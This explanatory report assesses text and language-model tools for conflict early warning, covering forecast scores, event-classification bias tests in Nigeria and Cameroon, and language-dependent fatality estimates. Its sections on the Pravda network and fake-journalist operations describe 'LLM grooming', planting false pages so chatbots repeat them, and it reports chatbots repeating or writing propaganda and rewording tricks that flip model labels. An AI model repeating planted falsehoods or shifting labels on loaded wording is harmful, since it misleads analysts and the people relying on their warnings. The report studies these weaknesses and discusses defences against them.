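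The table below gives results for forecasting armed conflict in the next 12 months, tested on data from 2010 to 2022. ConflictForecast defines armed conflict as at least 0.5 deaths per million people in a month, which is 20 deaths in a country of 40 million. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random case that led to conflict higher than a random case that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The precision-recall area is roughly the model's average precision as the alarm threshold falls and the model catches more onsets.

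| | All onsets | Onsets after more than 60 months of peace |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, text version | 0.87–0.88 | 0.79–0.83 |
| AUC, combined version | 0.92–0.93 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Precision-recall area, text version | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Precision-recall area, combined version | 0.71 | 0.15 |

The forecasts for peaceful countries have almost as high an AUC as the others, but their precision-recall area shows that most of their alarms are false. When the combined version catches 20% of the onsets in these countries, its precision is also about 20%, so for every 100 onsets it would catch 20, miss 80 and raise about 80 false alarms. That is still much better than picking countries at random, because the base rate is only a few per cent.

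Text alone does worse on average, but the gap narrows in peaceful countries. At the strictest alarm thresholds, the text version can have higher precision, and Mueller and colleagues suggest it to users looking for unexpected conflicts. They give no score for history alone, so the table doesn't show exactly how much text adds. *Using Past Violence and Current News to Predict Changes in Violence* gives a better indication. Its combined model relied largely on past violence, but text meaningfully improved predictions of rare outbreaks in previously peaceful countries.

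Text also makes forecasts more likely to predict changes that don't happen. Mueller and colleagues counted an escalation when a country's average deaths over the next three months moved into a higher band, for example from between 0.5 and 1.5 per million people to more than 1.5. The text version correctly predicted 82% of escalations, and the combined version 71%. But when the level of violence stayed the same, the text version was right only 52% of the time, compared with 87% for the combined version. There were 21,344 such cases, so the text version wrongly predicted a change about 10,200 times, compared with about 1,100 escalations it predicted correctly.

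The other advantage of text is speed. ConflictForecast usually updates the text version in the first week of the month, but it can't update the combined version until UCDP's death counts arrive around the 20th. Neither version covers invasions of one country by another, so the 2026 war with Iran was outside their scope.

### A language model trained on tweets

*Predicting organized collective violence through hostile discourse in social media* (2025), published in EPJ Data Science, uses a language model that only classifies text. The work grew out of a master's thesis, *Predicting Collective Violence from Coordinated Hostile Information Campaigns in Social Media* (2022), for which Mendieta collected archived tweets from the areas around violent events that took place from August 2013 to July 2014. The tweets were posted shortly before and after each event.

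*Model Card for m2im/smaller_labse_finetuned_twitter*, by Mendieta and Warren, describes a language model trained further on tweets in 68 languages. The original model represents sentences from different languages as comparable lists of numbers. Mendieta and Warren trained it to assign six labels, which mark whether a tweet was posted in the seven days before or after a violent event, and whether it came from within 10, 30 or 50 km of the event.

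The finished model has an AUC of 0.72. In the thesis, similar language models scored about 0.73 and the best traditional method, a random forest, scored 0.60 on the same kind of data. The language models were clearly better at this task, but the task falls short of forecasting. The model is most reliable for tweets posted near an event after it has happened, when people are presumably writing about the violence itself. It is weaker on tweets from before the violence, which a warning system needs, and at 50 km it often confuses tweets from before the violence with those from after.

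None of the six labels represents an ordinary week in a town where no violence follows, so an early-warning office can't use the AUC to estimate how many false alarms to expect from peaceful places. The traditional methods in the comparison also used tweets, so the scores don't show whether tweets add anything to a record of past violence. Mendieta and Warren advise against using the model on single tweets, on long wars such as the one in Ukraine, or in places with a lot of unrelated chatter, such as Washington, D.C.

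### Which text method works best

ConflictForecast and the tweet model use different data to predict different things, so comparing their scores doesn't show which method is better. *Text as Data for Crisis-Early Warning* (Walterskirchen, 2026) compared several methods on one standard conflict-prediction task. The simplest methods count words from a list; one list covered conflict, and two covered positive and negative sentiment. A word-scaling method places each text on a line according to its vocabulary. The comparison also included a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and topic models that allow for change over time.

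Walterskirchen concludes that the choice of method should depend on which texts are available and what other data the forecast already uses. An office with good event data therefore can't assume that a newer language model will improve its forecasts. In *Introducing an Interpretable Deep Learning Approach to Domain-Specific Dictionary Creation*, Häffner, Hofer and colleagues had earlier built a simpler tool, a conflict word list, partly because complex models cost more to run and are harder to interpret. With a word list, an analyst can see which words raised the risk score and look up the articles they came from, which would make a planted story easier to find.

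### Where false material can enter

The most direct way to manipulate a forecast is to plant false stories or posts in the sources it draws on. ConflictForecast's short list of sources excludes most of the web, but three of the five are news agencies or aggregators, so a false story in a local outlet could still arrive through one of them. A topic model doesn't distinguish true stories from false ones, and it may even assign similar topics to an article denying that there has been any fighting and one reporting a battle. A single story would make little difference, though, because the system averages over many articles and then smooths the result over several months.

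Governments can also distort the news by censoring it. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that censorship biases their data, but cite earlier tests in which it caused no obvious failure in predicting the onset of conflict after long periods of peace.

Social media is more exposed to manipulation than news because anyone can post. Online consultations have the same problem, since organised groups can take part in large numbers. Removing every fake account wouldn't necessarily improve a forecast, because the accounts may be part of a coordinated hostile campaign, which Mendieta's thesis treats as a possible sign of coming violence. A wave of fake accounts calling for attacks on a minority may mean that somebody is preparing an attack, or that somebody wants a calm town to look dangerous.

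False claims can also get into event data. In March 2026 Kuwait's air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, and Iranian state media claimed that Iran had shot down one of them. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, notes that Chinese state outlets also spread the claim. A dataset that included this claim would record friendly fire as an Iranian attack. The error would be harder to notice than an invented battle because the date would be right and the aircraft real.

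The risk is greater when software codes the news reports. *Catching the trigger*, a study of conflict between states, bases its predictions on monthly counts of news events scraped from the web. In a fully automated process like this, a false report can reach the forecast without anyone reading it. If a language model codes the reports, rewording one without changing its facts may also change the result.

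Third, false web pages can reach a language model. A developer may include them in the model's training data, or a chatbot may find them in a web search. Some researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with falsehoods in the hope that language models will repeat them.

### The Pravda network

Most of the evidence on grooming concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes sites that target more than 80 countries and regions and rely heavily on machine translation. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted about 150 sites in the network in March 2025 and had identified 370 by April 2026, of which 286 were active. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found that the network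 still gave readers in the EU access to Russian media that the EU had sanctioned.

In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the chatbots repeated the network's arguments a third of the time. NewsGuard attributed this to the large amount of pro-Kremlin material in search results and web crawler data.

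*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this explanation. In April 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each one four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of these used the links to support a falsehood.

Almost all of the 34 answers came from very specific questions about things that mainstream media hadn't covered. The researchers argue that the answers resulted from "data voids", topics with so little reliable coverage that a search finds mostly poor sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers even though they flagged the claim as disinformation. The researchers' own test was small and entirely in English, and they say it can't rule out other explanations.

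The data-void explanation is much less reassuring for early warning than for most people, who rarely ask about obscure incidents. Conflict analysts routinely ask questions such as whether militiamen burned a particular village last night, and many of the places they watch get little news coverage. It makes little difference to them whether somebody planted a false page to influence chatbots or the page was just the only one available.

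NewsGuard and others ran new tests in 2026. Blachez tested Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, on false claims about the Iran war. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) compared answers in two languages. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard to test chatbots on claims from China, Iran and Russia.

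| Systems tested | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Le Chat, April 2026 | Ten false claims, each put in three ways, in English | Repeated 1 of 10 when asked neutrally, 6 of 10 when the question assumed the claim was true, and 8 of 10 when asked to write propaganda |
| 11 AI tools, July 2026 | Ten pro-China claims | Repeated 33% in Mandarin and 24% in English |
| Six chatbots, July 2026 | 30 questions about 15 claims, in English | Correctly rejected about three-quarters |

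Le Chat's headline figure was 50%, but this includes requests to write propaganda, which test whether a chatbot will help a propagandist rather than whether propaganda has misled it. Without those requests, the figure is 7 out of 20, or 35%. The wording of questions also made a large difference, so an analyst would be safer asking whether Iran shot down an aircraft than asking how Iran did it.

The tests used different claims and different chatbots, so they can't show whether chatbots have improved since 2025. They do support the idea that the available sources affect accuracy. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap between Mandarin and English to chatbots using different sources in each language. NPR also cites research by Morgan Wack, who found more inaccurate answers where reliable sources were sparse and questionable ones were common. Results in English may therefore be a poor guide to chatbots'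 accuracy in the language of a country with few independent media outlets.

In NPR's comparison with ordinary search engines, chatbots left a false claim completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Some chatbot answers included a warning but placed it awkwardly. Meta AI, for example, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Somebody shortening that answer for a minister's brief could easily drop the warning.

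### Fake journalists and a fake research centre

Propagandists can also place material outside their own websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes an Iranian and a Russian operation that used ChatGPT. The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They posted more after the war with Iran began.

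An early-warning tool that uses a language model to search the web for news about Iran could pick up articles like these, and might treat articles by several of the fake journalists as independent confirmation of the same story. ConflictForecast would probably miss them unless one of its five sources carried them.

The Russian operation would be difficult to catch by looking for AI-written text. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the recruits' original research. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, including making fake leaked documents.

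Nobody appears to have documented a case in which planted material changed the output of a working conflict early-warning system. The Pravda studies tested public chatbots, and OpenAI's account concerns the people who produced the articles. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Most alarms about new wars are false, so a deliberately caused one would be hard to tell from the rest, and a government that discovered one might not disclose it.

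### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to give more weight to trusted sources or block bad ones. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested a blocklist on 2,183 pages in nine languages that search engines returned for queries about Russian propaganda themes. Trained coders judged that 388 supported a propaganda narrative. The blocklist missed most of these, because many were on mainstream sites.

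Judging each page by its content worked better. The best language model reached an F1 score of 0.73 (F1 combines precision and recall). Smaller language models flagged too many pages because they mistook discussing a narrative for supporting it. The same mistake caused most disagreements between the human coders.

Blocked material can also reach a chatbot through social media. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, but The Decoder reports that it then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

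Developers can filter training data too. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded blacklisted websites and filtered Russian-language pages by topic, because Russian law suppresses other views on some subjects. Filtering is a particular problem in early warning, where propaganda can be useful evidence. A government that suddenly starts accusing its neighbour of atrocities may be preparing the public for war. An office that monitors the region would often do better to keep such propaganda and label its source.

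Cutting off a chatbot's internet access stops it from retrieving planted pages. The French armed forces ministry told NewsGuard that its customised version of Le Chat has no web access. Staff would then have to supply any recent news themselves, and any false material already in the training data would remain.

Human coding, which ACLED and UCDP still rely on, is slower and more expensive but handles cases like the F-15s better. A coder can compare the Kuwaiti, American and Iranian accounts and leave the attacker unidentified until the facts are clearer. This helps much less when the only report is false.

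Cross-checking works if the sources are independent. A hundred Pravda sites with the same translated article amount to one source, so an analyst has to find out where a story began. Searching in other languages can help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a chatbot had found a correction that existed only in Turkish. ConflictForecast's users can also compare its two versions. If the text version's forecast rises sharply and the combined version's doesn't, somebody should read the articles behind the change. A planted story could have caused the rise, but it could also be the early signal that the text version is meant to catch.

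Waiting gives journalists and fact-checkers time to expose a false story. One of the false claims that Le Chat repeated came from a fake news site registered only a day before it published the story. ConflictForecast users who wait about two weeks for the combined version also get UCDP's latest death counts. But a country at peace has no conflict deaths to count until violence starts, so by the time event data confirm a warning, it may be too late to prevent the conflict.

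## Language models classifying violence in Nigeria and Cameroon

At ACLED and UCDP, people classify each event in the data by type. A language model could do this in seconds, but if it tended to classify one side's violence too leniently, the error would carry over into every count and forecast based on its labels.

In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) looked for this problem in two countries with long wars. Nigeria has faced an insurgency by the jihadist group Boko Haram since 2009. In Cameroon, protests in the English-speaking regions in 2016 grew into a separatist war. The paper wrongly cites VIEWS, a statistical system, as an example of what language models make possible.

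### The task and the scores

Muki and Owolabi took 1,000 ACLED events per country from 2020 to 2024. Half involved state actors, such as soldiers and police, and the other half non-state actors, such as rebels and militias. Each model read ACLED's short note on an event and chose one of six types: violence against civilians, battles, explosions and other remote violence, protests, riots, or strategic developments, which include arrests, looting and surrenders.

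Four of the models were small, general-purpose ones that anyone can download: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The other two were AfroConfliBERT, which can only classify text, and AfroConfliLLAMA, a version of Llama. Muki and Owolabi made both by training existing models further on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

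| Model | Accuracy, Cameroon | Accuracy, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.618 | 0.654 |
| OLMo | 0.662 | 0.760 |
| Llama | 0.688 | 0.785 |
| Mistral | 0.699 | 0.793 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 0.964 | 0.970 |

The tuned models' lead is probably larger than it would be in practice. The paper doesn't say whether the test events were kept out of the 81,104 training events, so the tuned models may have been trained on some of them. The notes are also easier to classify than a newspaper article, because an ACLED researcher has already picked out the actors and the action and described them in ACLED's usual style. Muki and Owolabi checked which piece of text most influenced AfroConfliBERT's choice in 20 events. It was a verb such as "ambushed" in 60% of them and a punctuation mark in the other 40%, so the model may have partly learned how ACLED formats its notes.

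The open models were at a disadvantage because their instructions named the six event types without giving ACLED's definitions, which a user could easily add. When militants looted two houses in Waza, Cameroon, ACLED coded the event as a strategic development, but all four open models classified it as violence against civilians. ACLED's rule is not clear from the name "strategic developments" alone.

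The open models were also overconfident. In Cameroon, Llama's labels with confidence below 80% were right only about 15% of the time. Muki and Owolabi corrected the confidence scores against actual results and kept only the labels with at least 90% confidence. This left Mistral with labels for 53% of the Cameroonian events, at 81% accuracy, and people would have to code the other 47%. The calculation covers only the four open models, although the paper's conclusion applies the 47% to "even the strongest models".

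### Battles and attacks on civilians

If a model labels a riot as a protest, a monthly total will be slightly wrong. Confusing a battle with an attack on civilians is much more serious. Labeling a battle as an attack on civilians implies that one side did something close to a war crime, and the opposite error can hide a massacre. The distinction follows international humanitarian law, which allows attacks on combatants and prohibits attacks on civilians.

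| Model | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians | | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Cameroon (of 339) | Nigeria (of 409) | Cameroon (of 362) | Nigeria (of 273) |
| Gemma | 62 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | 35 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 16 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| OLMo | 14 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In Cameroon, Gemma labelled 18.3% of battles as attacks on civilians and never made the opposite error. The mislabelled battles alone would add 62 attacks to the 362 real ones, an increase of 17%. An analyst who saw the rise could conclude that armed groups had started to target civilians.

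Gemma applied the label "violence against civilians" very freely, even to a 24-hour curfew in Nigeria's Plateau State. Its zero in the other direction is therefore not evidence of careful classification, since a program that gave every event that label would also score zero.

The counts show this lean consistently only for Gemma and Llama, although the paper's abstract describes it as a general feature of the open models. Mistral's lean was statistically significant in Cameroon but absent in Nigeria, where the model made three errors of each kind. OLMo's lean narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold in Cameroon and was negligible in Nigeria.

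Some of these errors are also debatable. In December 2023, gunmen in Oron, Nigeria, killed a police orderly and abducted a judge and a driver. ACLED coded this as a battle, presumably because of the armed police officer. Five of the six models, including both tuned ones, classified it as violence against civilians, a label many people would agree with.

Users often try to correct a model by putting solved examples in its instructions. Muki and Owolabi tried this with three and then five examples of each type. The table shows the Cameroonian battles that each model labelled as attacks on civilians and, in brackets, the attacks on civilians that it labelled as battles.

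| Model | No examples | Three per type | Five per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 62 (0) | 22 (9) | 34 (7) |
| Llama | 35 (0) | 19 (15) | 12 (13) |
| Mistral | 16 (6) | 32 (1) | 36 (1) |
| OLMo | 14 (6) | 11 (6) | 38 (3) |

With five examples, Llama made the two errors about equally often, but this was partly because it now labelled 13 real attacks on civilians as battles. Mistral and OLMo leaned much further towards one error than before. An office that found examples helpful with one model would have to test them again before switching to another. The choice of examples may also matter, because in all five examples of violence against civilians the attackers were soldiers or police, which could teach a model to associate the label with the state.

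### Do the models favour soldiers and police?

Muki and Owolabi also conclude that the models, including the tuned ones, are biased in favour of state actors. Much of their case rests on a measure called statistical parity difference:

gap = P(labelled as violence against civilians | state actor) − P(labelled as violence against civilians | non-state actor)

If a model gave this label to 20% of the state events and 50% of the non-state events, the gap would be −0.30. In Nigeria, the gap was −0.307 for AfroConfliBERT and −0.317 for AfroConfliLLAMA, which the paper treats as severe bias.

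But the measure ignores what happened in the events. If Nigerian soldiers mostly fight militias, and militias mostly attack villagers, a perfect coder would also produce a large negative gap. AfroConfliBERT classified 97.2% of the Nigerian events correctly, so it made 28 errors. Each group has 500 events, so one error changes a group's rate by 0.002, and all 28 could move the gap by at most 0.056. ACLED's own labels must therefore have a gap between −0.251 and −0.363, and the model reproduced most or all of it.

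The same calculation for AfroConfliLLAMA, which made 30 errors, gives a range of −0.257 to −0.377. Mistral's gap of −0.323 and OLMo's of −0.327 fall inside both ranges. Gemma was the least accurate model but would look like the fairest because it had the smallest gap in Nigeria, −0.182.

According to the abstract, state actors in Nigeria are "legitimized 36.5% more often" than non-state actors in identical tactical contexts. But the largest gap in the results is −0.364, for Llama, and the two groups' events were not matched by context. An event that isn't labeled as an attack on civilians also isn't necessarily "legitimized" as a battle, since it could be an arrest or a protest.

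None of this clears ACLED's data of bias, since no comparison with its labels can reveal killings by soldiers that went unreported.

Error rates are a better test because they compare a model's label for each event with ACLED's. The true positive rate is the share of real attacks on civilians that a model labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of other events that it wrongly labels as attacks on civilians. The table gives each rate for state actors minus the rate for non-state actors, in percentage points. A dagger marks differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

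| Model | True positives, Cameroon | True positives, Nigeria | False positives, Cameroon | False positives, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −0.7 | −1.2 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| Llama | −3.3† | 0.0 | −4.8 | −17.7† |
| Mistral | +2.9 | −22.5† | −14.5† | −5.3† |
| OLMo | +8.9† | −12.5† | −8.3† | −7.3† |
| AfroConfliBERT | −1.0 | −4.0 | +8.4† | −0.6 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −3.8 | −6.6† | +1.3 | −0.8 |

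Negative numbers mean a model was more lenient towards the state. Eleven of the 24 differences are significant, and nine of those are negative, which is far more than chance would produce. Mistral's results for Nigeria are the most worrying. The model was 22.5 points less likely to recognise an attack on civilians when soldiers or police had carried it out, so a human rights office that relied on it would miss many abuses by the state.

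The lean isn't universal, though. Gemma showed no significant difference, and OLMo recognised state violence better than non-state violence in Cameroon. The tuned models each showed one significant difference, in opposite directions. AfroConfliBERT wrongly accused Cameroon's state forces more often than non-state groups. The error rates therefore support the claim that Mistral, OLMo and, in Nigeria, Llama are biased, but not the abstract's claim that the tuned models are about as biased as the open ones.

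These differences could also arise because state violence against civilians is harder to classify, since it often happens around crowds and curfews. When a soldier fired at a crowd during local elections in Gwanki and killed a girl, Llama and Mistral labelled the event a protest. Three open models gave the same label when police attacked a journalist over a curfew. But those three also chose "protest" when unidentified gunmen in Owerri fired shots to enforce a stay-at-home order, so the setting may have misled them more than the attacker's identity did.

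Changing only the attacker and checking whether the label changes would settle this directly. Muki and Owolabi replaced actors in some notes, and no model changed its labels significantly more often than it did after trivial edits. However, the replacements listed in the results are all other names for state forces, such as "armed forces" or "government troops". Replacing soldiers with separatists in the same sentence would be a much stronger test.

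### Changing the wording

The actor replacements were part of a larger perturbation test, which changes the wording of a note and checks whether the model's label changes. The flip rate is the share of labels that change. Muki and Owolabi used only events that were fairly clear to the models. They also made neutral edits, such as changing Monday to Tuesday, to measure how often labels changed when the edit was irrelevant.

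The abstract reports that adding the phrase "violating human rights" changed the label in 66.7% of cases from Cameroon. This figure is based on only six cases, apparently one event given to six models, four of which changed their label. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 96%. The 50% figure for the verb "engaged" also comes from six cases.

The larger samples show a smaller effect:

| Added wording | Cases | Flip rate, Cameroon | Flip rate, Nigeria |
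|---|---|---|---|
| "unprovoked" | 114 per country | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| "using excessive force" | 114 per country | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| Neutral edits | 90 in Cameroon, 114 in Nigeria | 12.2% | 4.4% |

In Nigeria, condemning language changed the label about four to five times as often as a neutral edit did. In Cameroon, the difference was too small to rule out chance, mainly because the models often changed their labels even after neutral edits. Llama, for example, did so after four of 15. The 114 cases also provide less evidence than 114 separate notes would, because they consist of 19 notes, each given to six models.

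OLMo's and Mistral's labels changed most often when the notes were edited. In Nigeria, condemning phrases changed 34.2% of OLMo's labels and 26.3% of Mistral's, out of 38 edited notes for each model. AfroConfliBERT changed 7.9% of its labels in Nigeria and none in Cameroon. Some types of edit changed up to 14.3% of AfroConfliLLAMA's labels, more than the abstract's "near-zero" suggests.

Some edits can justify a different label. One changes "killed" to "did not kill", which changes the facts. The phrase "violating human rights" suggests that the victims were civilians, so a careful human coder might also reconsider the event. "Unprovoked" is a fairer test, because an ambush on an army patrol is still a battle even if the patrol did nothing to provoke it.

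These results suggest that a press office can influence a model through its choice of words, without inventing an event. A rebel group could raise the count of attacks on civilians by calling every army raid unprovoked. There is less evidence that an army could lower it by adding phrases such as "in self-defense". Those phrases produced flip rates of 0 to 20%, and no model's rate was significantly above its rate for neutral edits. However, each model was tested on only 20 such notes per country, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

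Asking the model to explain its label would not reliably reveal the problem. When Llama changed a label, its explanation also changed 98% of the time but mentioned the added words only 18% of the time. For Mistral, the figures were 81% and 8%. An analyst could therefore read a sensible account of who did what to whom without learning that a single adjective had changed the label.

### Larger models and fuller instructions

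The four open models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Muki and Owolabi chose them because they are cheap and quick to run. An aid agency might choose them for the same reasons, or to keep sensitive reports on its own computers. They are much weaker than the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so their scores are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested larger models on similar material in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 100 summaries of political violence in Pakistan between 1988 and 2011 and asked 13 language models to sort them into 12 types, such as assassination, terrorism and riot. The instructions included full definitions and rules for difficult cases. The three researchers, who are doctoral students in political science, coded the same summaries.

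Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Against the dataset's original labels, GPT-5.5 scored 0.64 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, while the three researchers averaged 0.46. This shows that a recent large model can apply a detailed conflict codebook better than an educated newcomer can, but not that it would beat ACLED's staff. Professional coders practise together and discuss hard cases, which the three researchers had not done.

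Mistral 7B, one of the models that Muki and Owolabi tested, agreed with people much less than the other 12 models did in Nakamura and colleagues' main study, which covered 14 other political text tasks. For one of those tasks, the researchers wrote clearer rules, which raised agreement among themselves from 0.27 to 0.64 and helped most recent models, but Mistral 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

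The 13 models also disagreed most about the Pakistani events that the researchers had disagreed about. An office could therefore give each report to several models and have a person check the ones they disagree on. This method can't catch an error that all the models share. For example, an office using only the four open models would have missed their error about the looting in Waza, because all four gave the same wrong answer.

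Nakamura and colleagues did not measure whether the large models confused battles with attacks on civilians or treated soldiers and rebels differently. Better overall agreement makes a large bias less likely but can't rule one out, because even a model that makes few errors could make most of them in favour of one side.

In one study, fuller instructions also helped smaller models, but not enough to match an older system built specially for the task. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on news sentences, asking them which of 15 types of action one actor had taken toward another. Under the strict coding rules, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest, and ending it after negotiations is a concession. With only the names of the codes, the models had an average F1 of 0.457 across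 the 15 types. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. The older system reached 0.824.

He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook without changing the definitions. Accuracy on 312 examples rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, but 21.2% of the labels changed. The models got some examples wrong that they had previously got right, but corrected about as many errors.

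An accuracy score would not reveal this problem, which could seriously mislead early-warning analysts because they look for changes over time. If an office reorganised its instructions in June, some kinds of event could suddenly become more common in its data, and analysts could mistake the shift for a change in the war. The office would have to recode its older reports with the new instructions before comparing the months. ACLED also changes its rules sometimes, but its coders would not code an event differently because two pages of the codebook were in a different order.

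### When the language of the question changes the death toll

The notes in the Nigerian and Cameroonian test were in English, although much of Cameroon's press is in French. Conflict analysts and the parties to a conflict work in many languages, and a chatbot may give them different facts depending on the language they use.

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) tested this on airstrikes. They randomly chose 50 Israeli strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish strikes on Kurds from UCDP's event data. For each strike, they gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the attacker, date and place, and asked how many people had died. Because the model's answers vary, they asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the attacked group's language. GPT-3.5 also did the translation, and native speakers checked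 a sample.

The model gave lower death tolls in the attacker's language, with an average gap of 34 ± 11% between Hebrew and Arabic and 33 ± 12% between Turkish and Kurdish. The amount of training text in each language seems unlikely to explain this. Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, while Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish, but the tolls were lower in the attacker's language in both pairs.

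Steinert and Kazenwadel calculate each percentage gap by dividing the difference between the two estimates by their average. If the Arabic answer for a strike is 20 deaths, a 34% gap means a Hebrew answer of about 14, which is 29% lower.

These figures also leave out answers in which the model denied that the strike had happened or described another event. Such answers were much more common in Hebrew and Turkish. Some Turkish answers to questions about Kurdish deaths described 13 Turkish captives whom the Kurdish armed group PKK had killed in a cave in 2021. If all the omitted answers counted as zero deaths, the average gap would exceed 50%.

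Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up the strikes in Arabic news reports and found that the reported deaths matched UCDP's counts. GPT-3.5's estimates were too high in both Arabic and Hebrew, though less so in Hebrew. They attribute this to the model failing to connect a particular strike to its death toll and using numbers from more famous attacks, or totals for a whole campaign. News coverage seems to explain the denials better than the overestimates. Only one of the 50 Turkish strikes had a Turkish news report that gave any death toll.

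The model's descriptions of strikes also varied with the language of the question. It mentioned killed children six times as often in Arabic as in Hebrew, and ten times as often in Kurdish as in Turkish. It used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic. Two delegations preparing for the same talks could consult the same chatbot and arrive with different death tolls and different ideas of who the victims were. Steinert warns in a University of Zurich news release that most users would find such a bias hard to detect. People generally know which side a newspaper is on, but they have no similar way to judge a chatbot.

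GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test on GPT-4 with ten strikes from each conflict and found the same pattern, though GPT-4 gave fewer exact numbers. Current chatbots can search the web, which should help them find the right death toll when a reliable report exists. But the gap may remain, because a search in Turkish may find nothing about a strike that the Turkish press ignored. Language still seems to matter, since chatbots in the 2026 tests repeated more false claims in Mandarin than in English.

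An analyst can check for the problem by asking the same question in each side's language and comparing the answers. Matching answers aren't necessarily accurate, since GPT-3.5's estimates were too high in both Hebrew and Arabic. For strikes that UCDP has already coded, looking up its low, best and high estimates is safer than asking a chatbot for a number.

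## Language models forecasting escalation in 22 countries

The tests in Nigeria and Cameroon concerned violence that had already happened, but early-warning offices also want to know what comes next. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o could predict if violence was about to get worse in 22 countries. A simple statistical model did better overall than either of them. Nemkova concludes that language models sort countries into categories rather than forecast conflict, and that they serve people in countries with little news coverage worst. The results support the first conclusion for these two models, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

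### How much news each conflict gets

A model trained on little text about a war has little to base a forecast on. Nemkova couldn't inspect the models' training data, so she used news coverage as a substitute and calculated an attention ratio for each country:

attention ratio = average English-language articles about conflict per month / average ACLED events per month

The averages cover January 2020 to February 2026, and the article counts come from GDELT, an automated database of world news. Myanmar has the lowest ratio, at 0.29 articles per event, and Israel has the highest, at 63.9.

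| Coverage | Articles per event | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 2 or fewer | Burkina Faso, Central African Republic, DR Congo, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan, Yemen |
| Medium | 2 to 10 | Colombia, Ethiopia, Haiti, Lebanon, Mali, Mexico, Nigeria, Palestine, Sudan, Syria, Ukraine |
| Heavy | More than 10 | Belarus, Iran, Israel, Poland |

A country can have a high ratio of articles to events without much news coverage if it has few events. Belarus and Poland had hardly any events, so even modest coverage puts them in the top group. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, more than any other country in the study, but its ratio is only 4.21 because it also had more than 266,000 events.

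### The task and the scores

For each case, the models received only the name of a country and the dates of a 30-day window. They had to predict whether deaths in that window would exceed 130% of the recent baseline. Because this threshold is relative, a rise from 10 deaths to 14 counts as an escalation, but a war that steadily kills thousands every month doesn't.

The statistical model was a logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of its inputs. Its eleven inputs were measures of recent violence, such as total deaths, the deadliest single event, and whether the last 14 days had been worse than the 14 before. The model wasn't given the country's name. Nemkova trained it on the earliest 60% of each country's months and compared all the methods on the rest. The comparison covered 660 cases, 30 per country, of which 132 were escalations.

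| F1 | Overall | Little coverage | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| Always answering yes | 0.333 | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |

A rule that always predicts escalation needs no knowledge of the world. It catches every escalation and is right 20% of the time, which gives an F1 score of 0.333 (2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2). GPT-4o therefore did no better overall than this rule.

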